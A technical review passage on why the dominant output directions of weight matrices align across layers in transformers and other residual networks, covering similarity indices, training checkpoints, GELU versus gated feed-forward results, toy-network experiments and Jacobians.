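The pattern also appears in ViT-Base/16, another Google model, which has 12 layers and processes images by cutting them into patches that it treats as tokens. Jeong and colleagues found an output alignment of 0.49 for its feed-forward sublayers, 17 times the 0.029 expected by chance in 768 dimensions. The alignment was 0.59 for the attention output matrix. As in the language models, alignment was lower on the side facing away from the stream, at 0.13 for the input directions of the feed-forward output matrix.

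ResNet-50, a convolutional network whose blocks also add their outputs to a running state, behaves differently. The convolutions that read from this state had an average alignment of 0.59, rising from 0.35 in the first of four stages to 0.83 in the last. The convolutions that write to it had an output alignment of 0.03, which is chance level.

The writing convolutions in ResNet-50 feed into batch normalisation, which rescales each channel before the addition. Jeong and colleagues raise the possibility that this step absorbs the structure on the output side, but do not resolve the question. If so, ResNet-50 and Gemma 3 would be exceptions for a similar reason, because in both models a later step changes what the raw weights produce.

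### Comparing individual writers

A layer's dominant output direction summarises thousands of hidden units. Min and Wang compare the units themselves. Their index, DOCS (distribution of cosine similarity), matches the columns of one weight matrix with those of another. The columns of W_down are the writers, so for output matrices DOCS measures how closely the writers of one layer resemble those of another. The calculation for layers A and B has four steps:

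1. Compute the cosine between every writer in A and every writer in B. For two layers of Llama-3.1-8B, this gives 14,336 × 14,336, or about 206 million, cosines.
2. For each writer in A, keep the largest absolute cosine, which belongs to its closest counterpart in B. Do the same for each writer in B.
3. Fit a Gumbel distribution, a standard model for the largest of many random values, to each of the two sets of maxima. Record its location, the value at which the fitted curve peaks.
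4. Average the two locations.

The result lies between 0 and 1 and does not depend on the order or length of the writers. Min and Wang chose this approach partly because several common indices, including centred kernel alignment (CKA), give the same score to any two orthogonal matrices, however different they are.

Even unrelated layers score above zero, because step 2 picks the best of thousands of candidates. For 14,336 random output directions in 4,096 dimensions, the chance level is about 0.062, five times the level for a single random pair.

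DOCS also reflects the typical writer and gives little weight to a few excellent matches. If 5% of the writers in each layer had an exact match in the other layer and the rest were random, the index would rise only from about 0.062 to 0.067.

For the same reason, a high output alignment need not produce a high DOCS score. If u₁ held 2% of a matrix's squared strength, a typical writer would have a cosine of about 0.14 with it. If two layers had the same u₁, that shared direction would add about 0.14 × 0.14 = 0.02 to the cosine between a writer in one layer and a writer in the other, well below the 0.062 that searching for the best match yields by chance.

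Min and Wang compare the output matrices of different layers in gemma-2-27b-it, an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model. Adjacent layers have the most similar output matrices, and similarity declines as the distance between layers grows. It rises again at the largest distances because the first and last layers resemble each other. Min and Wang suggest that both are close to the token embeddings, the vectors that represent vocabulary items at the model's input and output. They saw similar patterns in other matrices and other models.

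The first layer's output directions resemble the last layer's more than they resemble those of the middle layers. A direction that persisted through the whole stack would make the first layer resemble the middle layers too, so the likeness between the first and last layers is not evidence for such a direction. The model is better described as having similar output directions at its two ends and different ones in between.

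Similar layers also form groups, such as layers 7 to 12 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose W_up matrices are about twice as similar to one another as those of other layers are. Instruction tuning probably does not create these patterns. When Min and Wang compared base models with their tuned versions in the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families, every matrix had a similarity score above 0.7, so tuning had left most of the weights' structure intact.

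They also compared the experts in Mixtral-8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model with eight feed-forward blocks per layer. In many layers one expert differed clearly from the rest, so output matrices can differ clearly even within the same layer.

### Why similar activations do not imply similar weights

Studies of activations often find that neighbouring layers are very similar, but this doesn't show that their weights are similar, because each layer passes on the residual stream it received plus a small update. Suppose every update is a tenth as long as the original stream and perpendicular to everything before it. The cosine between the stream before and after one update is then 0.995. After ten updates, the cosine with the original stream is still 0.95, even though no two layers have written in the same direction.

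Looking only at the updates removes this copying, but two layers with unrelated weights can still respond to a set of texts in correlated ways. Min and Wang point out that this is because a sublayer's output depends on its input, and the skip connections make the inputs to different layers similar. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, similarity across layers followed a similar pattern for the inputs and outputs of the feed-forward sublayers.

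CKA, which researchers often apply to activations, measures whether tokens with similar outputs in one layer also have similar outputs in another. Rotating all of one layer's outputs leaves the score unchanged, so two layers can score high even if they write in perpendicular directions.

### Checkpoints from pretraining

A model's final weights show whether its layers are aligned, but not when they became aligned. Some developers also release checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. *Common Origins, Divergent Destinations* (ICML 2026) uses checkpoints to follow six models from four families: Pythia and BLOOM, which have GELU sublayers, and OLMo-2 and TinyLlama, which have SwiGLU sublayers. TinyLlama is built on the Llama 2 architecture.

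In all six models, adjacent layers align the dominant directions of their feed-forward sublayers early in training. This alignment begins at the output end of the model and spreads back towards the input. The GELU models keep it later in training, while the SwiGLU models gradually lose it. *Common Origins* attributes this difference to the activation function and ranks it among the most consequential differences in how modern transformers train.

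The abstract describes the measurement as alignment between "dominant MLP transformation directions", and the alignment that the GELU models keep as "weight-level", but it doesn't specify a matrix or formula. The direction measured in each layer could be u₁ of W_down, which would make the measurement output alignment. It could also be the leading input direction of W_up or the leading direction of the sublayer's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how the output responds to a small change in the input.

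Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, tracked singular vectors during the training of four kinds of network: an image classifier, an image generator, a speech recogniser and a transformer trained on Wikipedia text. A weak alignment between neighbouring matrices appeared among the top ranks soon after training began, but here too it faded, becoming more diffuse. Yunis found no clear trend across the networks.

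Yunis's study resembles *Common Origins* only in part, because Yunis measured the output-to-input match, not output alignment. Neighbouring matrices in the transformer can also belong to the same sublayer, and they are then compared among its hidden units rather than in the residual stream. The clearest pattern in Yunis's transformer came from the query and key matrices, so the study doesn't help explain why OLMo-2 and TinyLlama lose their alignment.

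### The conflict over SwiGLU

Llama-3.1-8B, a finished SwiGLU model, has an output alignment of 0.70, which is higher than expected if SwiGLU models lose their alignment during training. Jeong and colleagues also found clear output-side structure in the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, which *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists among the many open models that use SwiGLU.

The table below compares the two groups of results. Entries of "kept" or "lost" come from *Common Origins*, and the others from Jeong and colleagues. Percentages are the shares explained by three components.

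| Model | Feed-forward type | Normalises the output | Output directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GELU | no | structured |
| ViT-Base/16 | GELU | no | 0.49 |
| Pythia, BLOOM | GELU | no | kept |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SwiGLU | no | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | SwiGLU | no | 31% |
| Qwen3-8B | SwiGLU | no | 48% |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | SwiGLU | yes | 55% |
| TinyLlama | SwiGLU | no | lost |
| OLMo-2 | SwiGLU | yes | lost |
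| Gemma-3-12B | GeGLU | yes | at most 19% |

Every GELU model in the table is aligned, but only some of the gated models are. SwiGLU therefore does not always remove output alignment. Gating may still make alignment easier to lose, with some other factor determining whether a model loses it.

#### Different measures

The two studies may conflict because they measured different things. However, *Common Origins* would not have found a model like Llama unaligned just by using the input directions of W_gate or W_up. All three feed-forward matrices of Llama-3.1-8B are well aligned on the side facing the residual stream, at 0.80, 0.61 and 0.70.

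A measure that covers many directions can disagree with one that compares only the leading directions. The σ²-weighted version, for example, can be low even when the u₁ vectors are almost perfectly aligned. Llama's value matrices show a similar disagreement. Their leading input directions have an alignment of only 0.13, yet Min and Wang's heat map for the same matrices shows two groups of similar layers, one around layer 10 and the other after layer 21.

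Gating makes it harder to define one measure for both GELU and SwiGLU sublayers. In a GELU sublayer, the product W_down·W_up is a natural summary of how the sublayer maps the residual stream back to itself. A SwiGLU sublayer has two input matrices and no equivalent product, so a measure designed for one type may not mean the same thing for the other.

The conflict could also be a matter of wording. An alignment that fell from 0.95 to 0.70 during training could be described as dissolving, even though it would still be far above chance. Meta has not published checkpoints from Llama 3.1's pretraining, so outsiders cannot tell whether its alignment fell to 0.70 from a higher value.

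#### Output normalisation

When a model normalises its layer outputs, the learned gains could contain alignment that doesn't appear in the weight matrices. OLMo-2 and Gemma 3 both use output normalisation, and both have weak or declining alignment. ResNet-50, which uses batch normalisation, is also consistent with this explanation.

Jeong and colleagues compared best-matching attention heads in 12 language models and found that OLMo-2 had the lowest alignment for the attention output matrix, at 0.07, or 1.5 times chance. Alignment was even lower when they compared the whole matrix. They consider the low alignment consistent with the normalisation that follows the matrix. Feed-forward gating cannot be the direct cause, because the matrix is part of attention.

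Output normalisation can be only part of the explanation. TinyLlama loses its alignment without normalising its outputs. EXAONE-4.0-32B normalises the outputs of both its attention and feed-forward sublayers, much as OLMo-2 does, yet it has the largest feed-forward share of any SwiGLU model in the table. Repeating the decomposition with the gains multiplied into W_down would show how much normalisation contributes in OLMo-2 and Gemma 3.

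#### Gate or activation function

SwiGLU differs from a plain GELU sublayer in both its activation function and its gate. GeGLU has the gate but keeps GELU as the activation function, so it separates their effects. Gemma 3 uses GeGLU, so if its output directions really are unaligned, GELU alone is not enough to preserve alignment. Gemma's output normalisation prevents a firmer conclusion.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Less Is More*, made the comparison under controlled conditions. They trained models of about 270 million parameters on the same 2.5 billion tokens, with GELU, SwiGLU or GeGLU sublayers of equal parameter count. After 3% of training, the updates from upper feed-forward layers were 55% smaller with SwiGLU than with GELU, and 52% smaller with GeGLU. When they gave the GELU model the same hidden width as the gated ones, the updates were still 42% smaller with SwiGLU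 and 39% smaller with GeGLU.

The gate caused the smaller updates, not the activation curve. Zhu and colleagues were studying attention and did not measure alignment between layers, but their result makes gating a plausible influence on that alignment. Gating changes how much the feed-forward layers write early in training, when *Common Origins* finds that alignment forms.

The models in *Common Origins* cannot isolate this influence, because the two groups differ in other ways. Pythia and BLOOM use LayerNorm and have bias vectors, while OLMo-2 and TinyLlama use RMSNorm and have no biases. Either of these differences could explain the contrast between the groups equally well.

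*What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) describes how BLOOM's developers trained a GELU model and a SwiGLU model on the same 112 billion tokens. The average benchmark scores were nearly equal, at 42.79 and 42.95. The developers chose GELU for BLOOM because SwiGLU ran more slowly at first, a problem they later traced to an awkward choice of hidden width. Measuring output alignment in a matched pair like this would be far more informative about gating than comparing BLOOM with OLMo-2.

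#### Training length

The SwiGLU models in *Common Origins* also trained for much longer. Pythia and BLOOM trained on roughly 300 to 370 billion tokens, compared with up to 3 trillion for TinyLlama and at least 4 trillion for OLMo-2. The GELU models might have lost their alignment too if their training had continued.

Training length alone can't explain the conflict, because Llama-3.1-8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens and remains aligned. Training length relative to model size could explain why TinyLlama, at about 2,700 tokens per parameter, differs from Llama-3.1-8B, at about 1,900. But Qwen3-8B saw about 36 trillion tokens, or more than 4,000 per parameter, and its output directions still have clear structure.

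Comparing checkpoints within each run would be more useful than comparing these totals. If alignment in OLMo-2 and TinyLlama falls steadily after 300 billion tokens, the GELU models' shorter training could explain much of the difference between the groups. Shorter training could not explain much of the difference if the SwiGLU models have already lost most of their alignment by then.

#### Model family and size

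Architecture alone doesn't predict the outcome either. TinyLlama has nearly the same design as Llama-3.1-8B, with SwiGLU, RMSNorm on the input and no biases, but it loses its alignment while Llama-3.1-8B has a lot. The remaining possible explanations are size (1.1 billion parameters against 8 billion), training data and optimiser settings. Yunis found that weight decay, a setting that continually shrinks the weights, strengthened the output-to-input match in some networks, so differences in training settings could matter here.

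Small SwiGLU models can develop output alignment. Jeong and colleagues briefly trained a 34-million-parameter model that did so, in line with the early phase in *Common Origins*. It is unknown whether small models are more likely to lose this alignment later.

Public checkpoints exist for all four model families in *Common Origins*. Computing u₁ of W_down at each checkpoint, with any output gains included, would allow a direct comparison with Llama-3.1-8B. Comparing u₁ between every pair of layers would also show whether layers still share a common subspace when alignment between neighbouring layers disappears.

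## Controlled training experiments on why the alignment arises

Released models differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to show why their layers align, so Jeong and colleagues trained small networks that differ in one component at a time. They propose that skip connections, which carry the residual stream past each sublayer unchanged, give neighbouring layers similar updates during training, and that nonlinearities then stop the layers from rotating away from one another. The evidence is good for matrices that read from the stream, but much of it does not apply to output matrices.

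### Why neighbouring layers receive similar updates

Training changes each matrix in small steps against its gradient, which records how the loss (the measure of the model's error) responds to each entry. For an output matrix W, the gradient has a simple form. At one token, the sublayer adds W·a to the stream. Let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the stream just after this addition, usually called the error. Raising the entry of W in row i and column j by a tiny amount ε adds ε·aⱼ to coordinate i of the stream, and so changes the loss by ε·δᵢ·aⱼ. Over all entries and all tokens t, this gives

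G = Σₜ δₜaₜᵀ

Each column of G is a weighted sum of the errors, so a gradient step can only add output directions that are combinations of errors.

The chain rule relates the errors at neighbouring layers:

δ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ = δ⁽ˡ⁾ + J⁽ˡ⁾ᵀδ⁽ˡ⁾

Here J⁽ˡ⁾ is the Jacobian of the update that layer l adds to the stream. The first term comes from the skip connection, which passes the error back unchanged. If each layer changes the stream only slightly, the second term is small and adjacent layers receive nearly the same error. Without the skip connection, only the second term remains, so each layer transforms the error through its own Jacobian.

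Similar errors are not quite enough to give two layers the same dominant output direction. The leading output direction of G is the leading eigenvector of

GGᵀ = Σₛ Σₜ (aₛ·aₜ) δₛδₜᵀ

so it also depends on how strongly the layer's activations at different tokens overlap. Suppose half the tokens have an error along p and the other half along a perpendicular direction q. A layer that is active mainly on the first half gets an update along p, and one that is active mainly on the second half gets an update along q, even though both received identical errors. If instead the activations at all tokens have a large part in common, every aₛ·aₜ is roughly the same positive number. The leading direction is then the sum of all the errors, which neighbouring layers share.

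In *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022) used this similarity of gradients to prove that if adjacent weight matrices in a linear residual network start within a distance proportional to 1/N of each other, where N is the number of layers, they stay that close throughout training. The proof assumes that each layer's update is scaled by 1/N, that the initial loss and weights are small, and that training follows gradient flow, an idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

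*Implicit regularization of deep residual networks towards neural ODEs* (Marion, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to nonlinear blocks with an input matrix and an output matrix, like a plain feed-forward sublayer. In the main setting, all output matrices start at zero and all input matrices start out identical. After any fixed training time, adjacent output matrices in a network of L layers differ by at most K/L, where K does not depend on L.

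These theorems show that training preserves similarity already present at the start. Transformers normally start from independent random matrices, so their alignment has to come from training. When Marion and colleagues trained image classifiers from independent random weights, the individual entries still varied irregularly from layer to layer after training. The dominant directions could still be aligned, because a few strong directions can agree across layers while the rest of each matrix stays random.

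### The toy networks

Jeong and colleagues ran most of their tests on networks that classify MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Each network has 16 layers and a stream of 256 numbers, and each layer has one square matrix:

h ← h + σ(W · h)

where σ is the activation function. They trained with Adam, an optimiser that scales the step separately for every weight, for 20 epochs (passes through the data).

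The table shows averages over three random seeds. "Res" means the network has skip connections, and "None" means it has no activation function. The third column shows the alignment of the leading input directions of the accumulated gradient, which is the sum of all gradients over training. The chance level is 0.05.

| Network | Test accuracy | Accumulated gradient, v₁ | Weights, v₁ | Weights, u₁ |
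|---|---|---|---|---|
| Res+ReLU | 97.6% | 0.961 | 0.959 | 0.937 |
| Res+GELU | 97.5% | 0.977 | 0.964 | 0.955 |
| Res+Tanh | 97.0% | 0.915 | 0.846 | 0.058 |
| Res+rotation-equivariant | 95.7% | 0.480 | 0.435 | 0.548 |
| Res+None | 90.9% | 0.851 | 0.257 | 0.260 |
| NoRes+ReLU | 72.7% | 0.106 | 0.360 | 0.647 |
| NoRes+None | 70.6% | 0.050 | 0.041 | 0.055 |

The results for input directions fit the gradient argument well. Skip connections make the inputs h of neighbouring layers similar, just as they make the errors similar. At the first backward pass, before any weight had changed, the gradients' input directions had an alignment of about 0.95 in a Res+ReLU network, compared with 0.36 to 0.37 without skip connections. The alignment of the weights themselves rose from 0.04 to 0.96 during training.

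The final weights are the initial weights plus everything the optimiser added, so aligned gradients should produce aligned weights only if the additions outgrow the random start. Jeong and colleagues tested this by changing Adam's settings so that its steps stayed small. With the usual initial weights, the gradients' input directions were still well aligned (0.945), but the weights were at chance on both sides. Shrinking the initial weights restored the alignment:

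| Initial weights | Weights, v₁ | Weights, u₁ | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual size | 0.047 | 0.052 | 96.8% |
| Standard deviation 0.005 | 0.529 | 0.337 | 92.3% |
| Standard deviation 0.001 | 0.929 | 0.853 | 90.7% |
| Standard deviation 0.0001 | 0.958 | 0.948 | 88.5% |

The most aligned of these networks was also the least accurate, so alignment is not simply a by-product of learning the task well.

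The main contrast, between networks with and without an activation function, holds in other settings. Output-side alignment was between 0.84 and 0.95 in Res+ReLU networks of 4 to 32 layers, and never exceeded 0.26 without an activation function. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead of Adam, alignment was 0.968 with ReLU and 0.072 without an activation function. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of colour photographs, the corresponding values were 0.951 and 0.065, though from a single seed.

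### How linear layers can turn at no cost

In the first table, Res+None has a well-aligned accumulated gradient (0.851), but its weights are not well aligned (0.257). Jeong and colleagues attribute this to the freedom of layers in a linear residual network to rotate relative to each other without changing what the network computes.

With T⁽ˡ⁾ = I + W⁽ˡ⁾, the whole stack computes the product T⁽ᴸ⁾ … T⁽²⁾T⁽¹⁾. Now choose an invertible matrix M⁽ˡ⁾ for each gap between layers, set M⁽⁰⁾ and M⁽ᴸ⁾ to the identity, and replace every layer by

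T⁽ˡ⁾ → M⁽ˡ⁾ T⁽ˡ⁾ (M⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾)⁻¹

Each layer now undoes the previous layer's change of coordinates, applies its original transformation, and then applies its own change of coordinates. In the product, every M cancels with its inverse, so the function and the loss stay the same.

The dominant output directions can change a great deal. If two layers in two dimensions both have a T with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), both W matrices have rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). Both layers therefore write along the first axis, and their output alignment is 1. Inserting a quarter turn after the first layer and undoing it before the second changes the first layer's W to rows (−1, −1) and (2, −1), and the second's to rows (−1, 2) and (−1, −1). The stack still multiplies the first coordinate by 4 and leaves the second unchanged, but the cosine between the two dominant output directions falls to 0.55.

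An activation function that acts on each coordinate separately rules this out, because the result depends on whether one rotates before or after applying it. For example, ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), and a quarter turn then gives (0, 1). If the quarter turn comes first, (1, −1) becomes (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged.

Jeong and colleagues checked the algebra by inserting random rotations of up to one radian between the layers of trained networks. In a linear network, with matching corrections at the input and output ends, input-side alignment fell from 0.167 to 0.053 while accuracy stayed at 91.5%. In a Res+ReLU network, the same operation cut accuracy from 97.6% to 50.2%, though alignment fell only from 0.958 to 0.776. This confirms that the corrections can compensate for rotations between layers in the linear network but not in the ReLU network.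 It does not show that the ReLU network needs alignment to work, because the rotations also disturb everything else about how the layers fit together.

### Symmetry or nonlinearity

ReLU differs from no activation function in two ways: it is nonlinear, and it does not commute with rotations. Jeong and colleagues argue that both properties matter. To measure the second, they define an equivariance error,

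E‖σ(Rz) − Rσ(z)‖² / E‖σ(z)‖²

where z is an input to the activation function in the trained network, R is a random rotation and E denotes an average. The error is zero if rotating before and after the function gives the same result. Across 12 nonlinear networks with skip connections and no normalisation, the ranking by equivariance error closely matched the ranking by input-side alignment (a rank correlation of 0.89).

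The clearest series uses LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a constant instead of setting them to zero. As that constant fell from 0.7 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the equivariance error rose from 0.07 to 8.8, and output-side alignment rose from 0.19 to 0.55, 0.85 and 0.93. But a smaller constant also makes the function more nonlinear, so this series can't separate the effect of nonlinearity from that of equivariance error.

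Other controls try to separate the effect of nonlinearity from that of breaking rotational symmetry. Scaling each coordinate by a fixed amount breaks rotational symmetry but is linear, and it left alignment at 0.163 on the input side and 0.179 on the output side. This is expected, because linear layers can absorb a change of coordinates regardless of any fixed scaling between them. LayerNorm, which is nonlinear, raised alignment to about 0.65 on both sides even without an activation function.

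They also tested the opposite case, nonlinearity without broken symmetry, using a function that keeps a vector's direction and sets its length to 1. This network, listed in the table as rotation-equivariant, scored 0.435 on the input side and 0.548 on the output side, compared with 0.911 and 0.929 for a LeakyReLU network of similar nonlinearity. They conclude that high alignment requires a nonlinearity that breaks rotational symmetry.

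The control supports their mechanism less strongly than it supports that conclusion. In the linear network, the accumulated gradient was aligned, but the weights lost the alignment. In the rotation-equivariant network, the accumulated gradient was poorly aligned (0.480), and the weights kept nearly all of that alignment. Jeong and colleagues note this difference, which also follows from the algebra, because any nonlinear branch, equivariant or not, removes the freedom that linear layers have. The control therefore shows that the choice of nonlinearity affects the gradients. The evidence that free rotation destroys alignment has to come from the linear network.

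### Alignment that forms and then collapses

In that case, a linear residual network gained alignment and then lost it. Jeong and colleagues initialized the weights with a standard deviation of only 0.0001, so that the accumulated updates dominated from the first epoch. The input-side alignment of the weights was 0.99 after one epoch, broke down between epochs 5 and 13, and had fallen to about 0.19 by epoch 15. By then, the layers' leading input directions had turned 83 to 90 degrees from where they were after the first epoch, each in a different direction. In a matching ReLU network, they turned only 15 to 31 degrees and did so together, which kept alignment at about 0.95.

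In the linear network, the gradients lost their alignment only after the weights did. Accuracy dipped from 92% to 61% at epoch 15 and then recovered, but alignment did not. Skip connections were therefore enough to create alignment in this network but not to maintain it.

To test whether the free rotation caused the collapse, they removed it from the training steps. If each M⁽ˡ⁾ is close to the identity, say I + A⁽ˡ⁾ with A⁽ˡ⁾ small, the substitution changes layer l by approximately

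A⁽ˡ⁾T⁽ˡ⁾ − T⁽ˡ⁾A⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾

All changes of this form leave the function the same. At every step, the researchers subtracted the part of Adam's update that had this form. This part made up 38% of the update's length in the first epoch and as much as 86% later.

With this part removed, accuracy did not crash, and alignment stayed between 0.83 and 0.93 over the period in which it fell to 0.16 in an unmodified run. Removing only 70% of it delayed the collapse from epoch 14 to epoch 26. When the subtraction stopped at epoch 25, alignment declined again and had collapsed by epoch 43. This is good causal evidence that rotation that does not increase the loss drives the collapse.

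This is only part of the explanation, because even with the subtraction at every step, alignment slowly fell to 0.53 by epoch 50, for reasons Jeong and colleagues could not identify. The collapse and projection runs also used one seed each and tracked only input directions.

Adam probably matters here. A gradient is always perpendicular to directions along which the loss does not change, so a step of plain gradient descent has no component along those directions, which is the kind of component removed in the experiment. Adam's steps do have one, because Adam rescales each entry of the gradient separately. Sander and colleagues proved that adjacent weights in a linear residual network stay close under gradient flow, and the collapse under Adam does not necessarily contradict their result.

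Gradient flow keeps certain combinations of the weights constant throughout training, but Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (*Transformative or Conservative?*, 2025) searched numerically for such constants in two-layer linear networks under a simplified version of Adam and found none except when every layer has width one. The SGD runs of Jeong and colleagues don't show whether a linear network would also drift without Adam, because the updates in those runs never grew larger than the initial weights.

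### An older theorem about a different alignment

Constants of this kind are behind the older theorem by Ji and Telgarsky on the output-to-input match in linear networks without skip connections. Under gradient flow, the matrix

W⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ᵀW⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ − W⁽ˡ⁾W⁽ˡ⁾ᵀ

never changes. The eigenvectors of its first term are the input directions of layer l+1, and those of its second term are the output directions of layer l. On data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, the loss can always fall further if the weights grow, so both terms grow without limit while their difference stays fixed. The two terms become nearly equal in proportion to their size, and so their leading eigenvectors must agree.

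The last matrix in these networks has a single row, so it has only one singular value. The near-equality extends this property backward from each matrix to the one before it, so one direction dominates every matrix. Ji and Telgarsky saw a weaker version of this dominance in the last three layers of AlexNet, a nonlinear image classifier.

A match between u₁ of one layer and v₁ of the next does not imply output alignment. The NoRes+None network is a linear chain of the same kind, and its output alignment was at chance.

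The proof does not carry over to residual networks with ReLU either. Marcotte and colleagues proved, for a class of such networks, that gradient flow conserves no quantity that depends only on one block's output matrix and the next block's input matrix. A similar proof for transformers would need to link these two matrices, which sit on either side of the residual stream. This result rules out one route to a proof, but the match could still occur. *Residual Alignment* (Li and Papyan, 2023) reports a related match in the Jacobians of trained residual networks.

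### What the toy output directions are

Each layer of the toy networks has one matrix, which comes before the activation function σ. The matrix's v₁ is a direction in the residual stream. But the layer applies σ to the matrix's output before writing it, so u₁, unlike the u₁ of W_down, is not a direction that the layer writes. The u₁ column of the first table therefore measures something different from output alignment in a language model.

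This also changes the gradient argument. In the toy networks, the gradient is

G = Σₜ (σ′(zₜ) ⊙ δₜ) hₜᵀ

where z = W·h and σ′ is the slope of the activation function. The slope multiplies each coordinate of the error, and for ReLU it is either 0 or 1. Neighbouring layers may receive the same error but block different coordinates of it. In an earlier set of runs by Jeong and colleagues, the output directions of single-step gradients had an alignment of 0.941 without an activation function and 0.035, which is chance level, with ReLU. An output matrix in a transformer has no such slope between it and the stream, so in this respect it resembles the linear network more than the ReLU one.

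It is not obvious how the ReLU networks still reach 0.937 on the output side. The accumulated gradient's output-side alignment did grow from about zero to 0.71 during training. The entries of u₁ may nearly all have the same sign, as they probably do on the output side of W_gate in Llama-3.1-8B. The equivariance error of the Res+ReLU networks was 193, which for ReLU means that only about 0.3% of the squared length of z comes from positive entries. Almost everything that W produces is therefore negative, and ReLU removes it. If the entries of u₁ shared a sign and varied around their average by about a quarter of its size, the cosine between two layers would be 0.94.

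Same-sign entries would also explain why NoRes+ReLU reaches 0.647 without skip connections. If this explanation is right, the toy ReLU networks have an aligned u₁ but write almost nothing along it.

The Tanh results suggest a different explanation in at least one case. Tanh maps every input to between −1 and 1 and treats positive and negative inputs symmetrically. In the standard Tanh network, 92 to 94% of the outputs were close to these limits, where the slope is nearly zero. Jeong and colleagues suggest that this blocks the error signal and keeps u₁ at chance. When they multiplied the inputs to tanh by 0.02, which keeps most of them in its nearly linear middle range, output-side alignment rose to 0.929.

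Of these networks, this one comes closest to the conditions of an output matrix. The error reaches W almost unchanged, and the function is still slightly nonlinear but not biased toward either sign. The network's high alignment supports the proposed causes on the output side, but the result comes from a single seed, and the network was less accurate than the standard one (93.0% against 96.3%).

Accuracy doesn't explain the output-side differences. In the same set of single-seed runs, the standard Tanh network reached 96.3% accuracy and a LeakyReLU network 96.4%, but their output-side alignments were 0.053 and 0.295. The order was reversed on the input side, at 0.862 for Tanh and 0.249 for LeakyReLU, so input-side alignment is a poor guide to output-side alignment.

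### A small transformer

Jeong and colleagues also trained transformers of about 34 million parameters, which do have output matrices in the right place. The models follow the Llama design, with 8 layers, a stream of 256 numbers, gated feed-forward sublayers and RMSNorm on the inputs. They trained each one on about 160 million tokens of Wikipedia text. The table shows the effect of changing or removing the activation function in the feed-forward sublayers. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

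| Activation in the gate | Perplexity | W_gate, v₁ | W_up, v₁ | W_down, u₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | 41.9 | 0.662 | 0.225 | 0.554 |
| ReLU | 42.8 | 0.820 | 0.308 | 0.532 |
| GELU | 41.9 | 0.804 | 0.350 | 0.507 |
| None | 43.2 | 0.366 | 0.359 | 0.517 |

After this short training run, output alignment was about ten times the chance level in all four models. Removing the activation function lowered W_gate's alignment from 0.662 to 0.366 but made no visible difference to the output matrix's alignment, which was 0.517 without it, within the range of the other three models. Each model was trained with one seed, so differences of a few hundredths could be chance.

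Jeong and colleagues attribute the alignment of W_down to the signals it receives from the preceding nonlinearity. Their ablation doesn't support this explanation, but it isn't strong evidence against it. It removes SiLU, but the sublayer still multiplies W_gate · Norm(h) by W_up · Norm(h), entry by entry. This product is itself nonlinear and breaks the rotational symmetry that linear layers have.

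Restoring that freedom in a transformer would be difficult. Even if the feed-forward sublayer were otherwise linear, RMSNorm would divide its input by a size that varies from token to token, so the sublayer could not fully absorb a change of coordinates in the skip path. Training diverged when Jeong and colleagues removed normalisation altogether in a slightly earlier version of the setup.

Removing the skip connections doesn't isolate their effect either. Output alignment in W_down fell to chance level (0.052), as the gradient argument predicts. But the model also learned very little, with a perplexity of 1,700, and a network that barely learns may fail to develop aligned output directions whatever its architecture.

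In a further intervention, Jeong and colleagues did create alignment on an output side by applying SiLU to the output of the attention value matrix, which normally has no nonlinearity of its own. The alignment of the matrix's output directions rose from 0.04 to 0.47, averaged over three seeds, with no clear change in perplexity. However, these directions describe coordinates inside the attention heads rather than in the residual stream, and those coordinates have no fixed correspondence between layers. The alignment could again come from entries that mostly share a sign, since SiLU, like ReLU, treats positive and negative inputs differently.

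A more direct test would use toy networks with two matrices per layer, where the second writes to the residual stream as W_down does. Training them with and without skip connections, with and without a nonlinearity between the matrices, and with Adam and SGD would test each proposed cause on the second matrix. For output matrices, the gradient argument is currently the better supported of the two explanations, because the error reaches them directly.

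## Alignment measured on running models with Jacobians

The weights show where a sublayer can write most strongly, but not how it responds to a particular text. To measure that response, some researchers run a model on a prompt and compute the Jacobian, J, of each block's update at the input the block receives (a block is one whole layer, attention and feed-forward together). Adding a small vector ε to that input changes the update by approximately J·ε. J is a d × d matrix whose left singular vectors lie in the residual stream, so researchers can compare them between layers as they compare the u₁ vectors of output matrices.

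### How the Jacobian differs from the weights

In a plain feed-forward sublayer, W_up turns the nudge into a change of W_up·ε in the inputs to the hidden units. Each unit multiplies its change by the slope of GELU at its current input zᵢ, and W_down maps the result into the stream. Leaving normalisation aside, this gives

J = W_down · D · W_up

where D is a diagonal matrix holding the slopes GELU′(zᵢ). *A Unified Matrix-Spectral Framework for Stability and Interpretability in Deep Learning* (2026) gives the same kind of product for feed-forward networks of any depth.

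Normalisation adds further factors to the Jacobian. RMSNorm at the input divides the nudge by the size of the stream, applies the learned gains, and removes any part of the nudge that points along h, since lengthening h does not change Norm(h). Normalisation at the output multiplies the product on the left by its own gains. The Jacobian of a Gemma or OLMo 2 sublayer therefore includes gains that a decomposition of the raw weights omits.

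In a gated sublayer the nudge changes both projections, which gives two terms:

J = W_down · (D₁ · W_gate + D₂ · W_up)

For each hidden unit, D₂ holds the gate's value, SiLU(gᵢ), where gᵢ is the gate's input. D₁ holds the slope of SiLU at gᵢ, multiplied by the unit's other projection.

The leading output direction of the plain sublayer's Jacobian is the leading eigenvector of

JJᵀ = W_down · (D · W_up · W_upᵀ · D) · W_downᵀ

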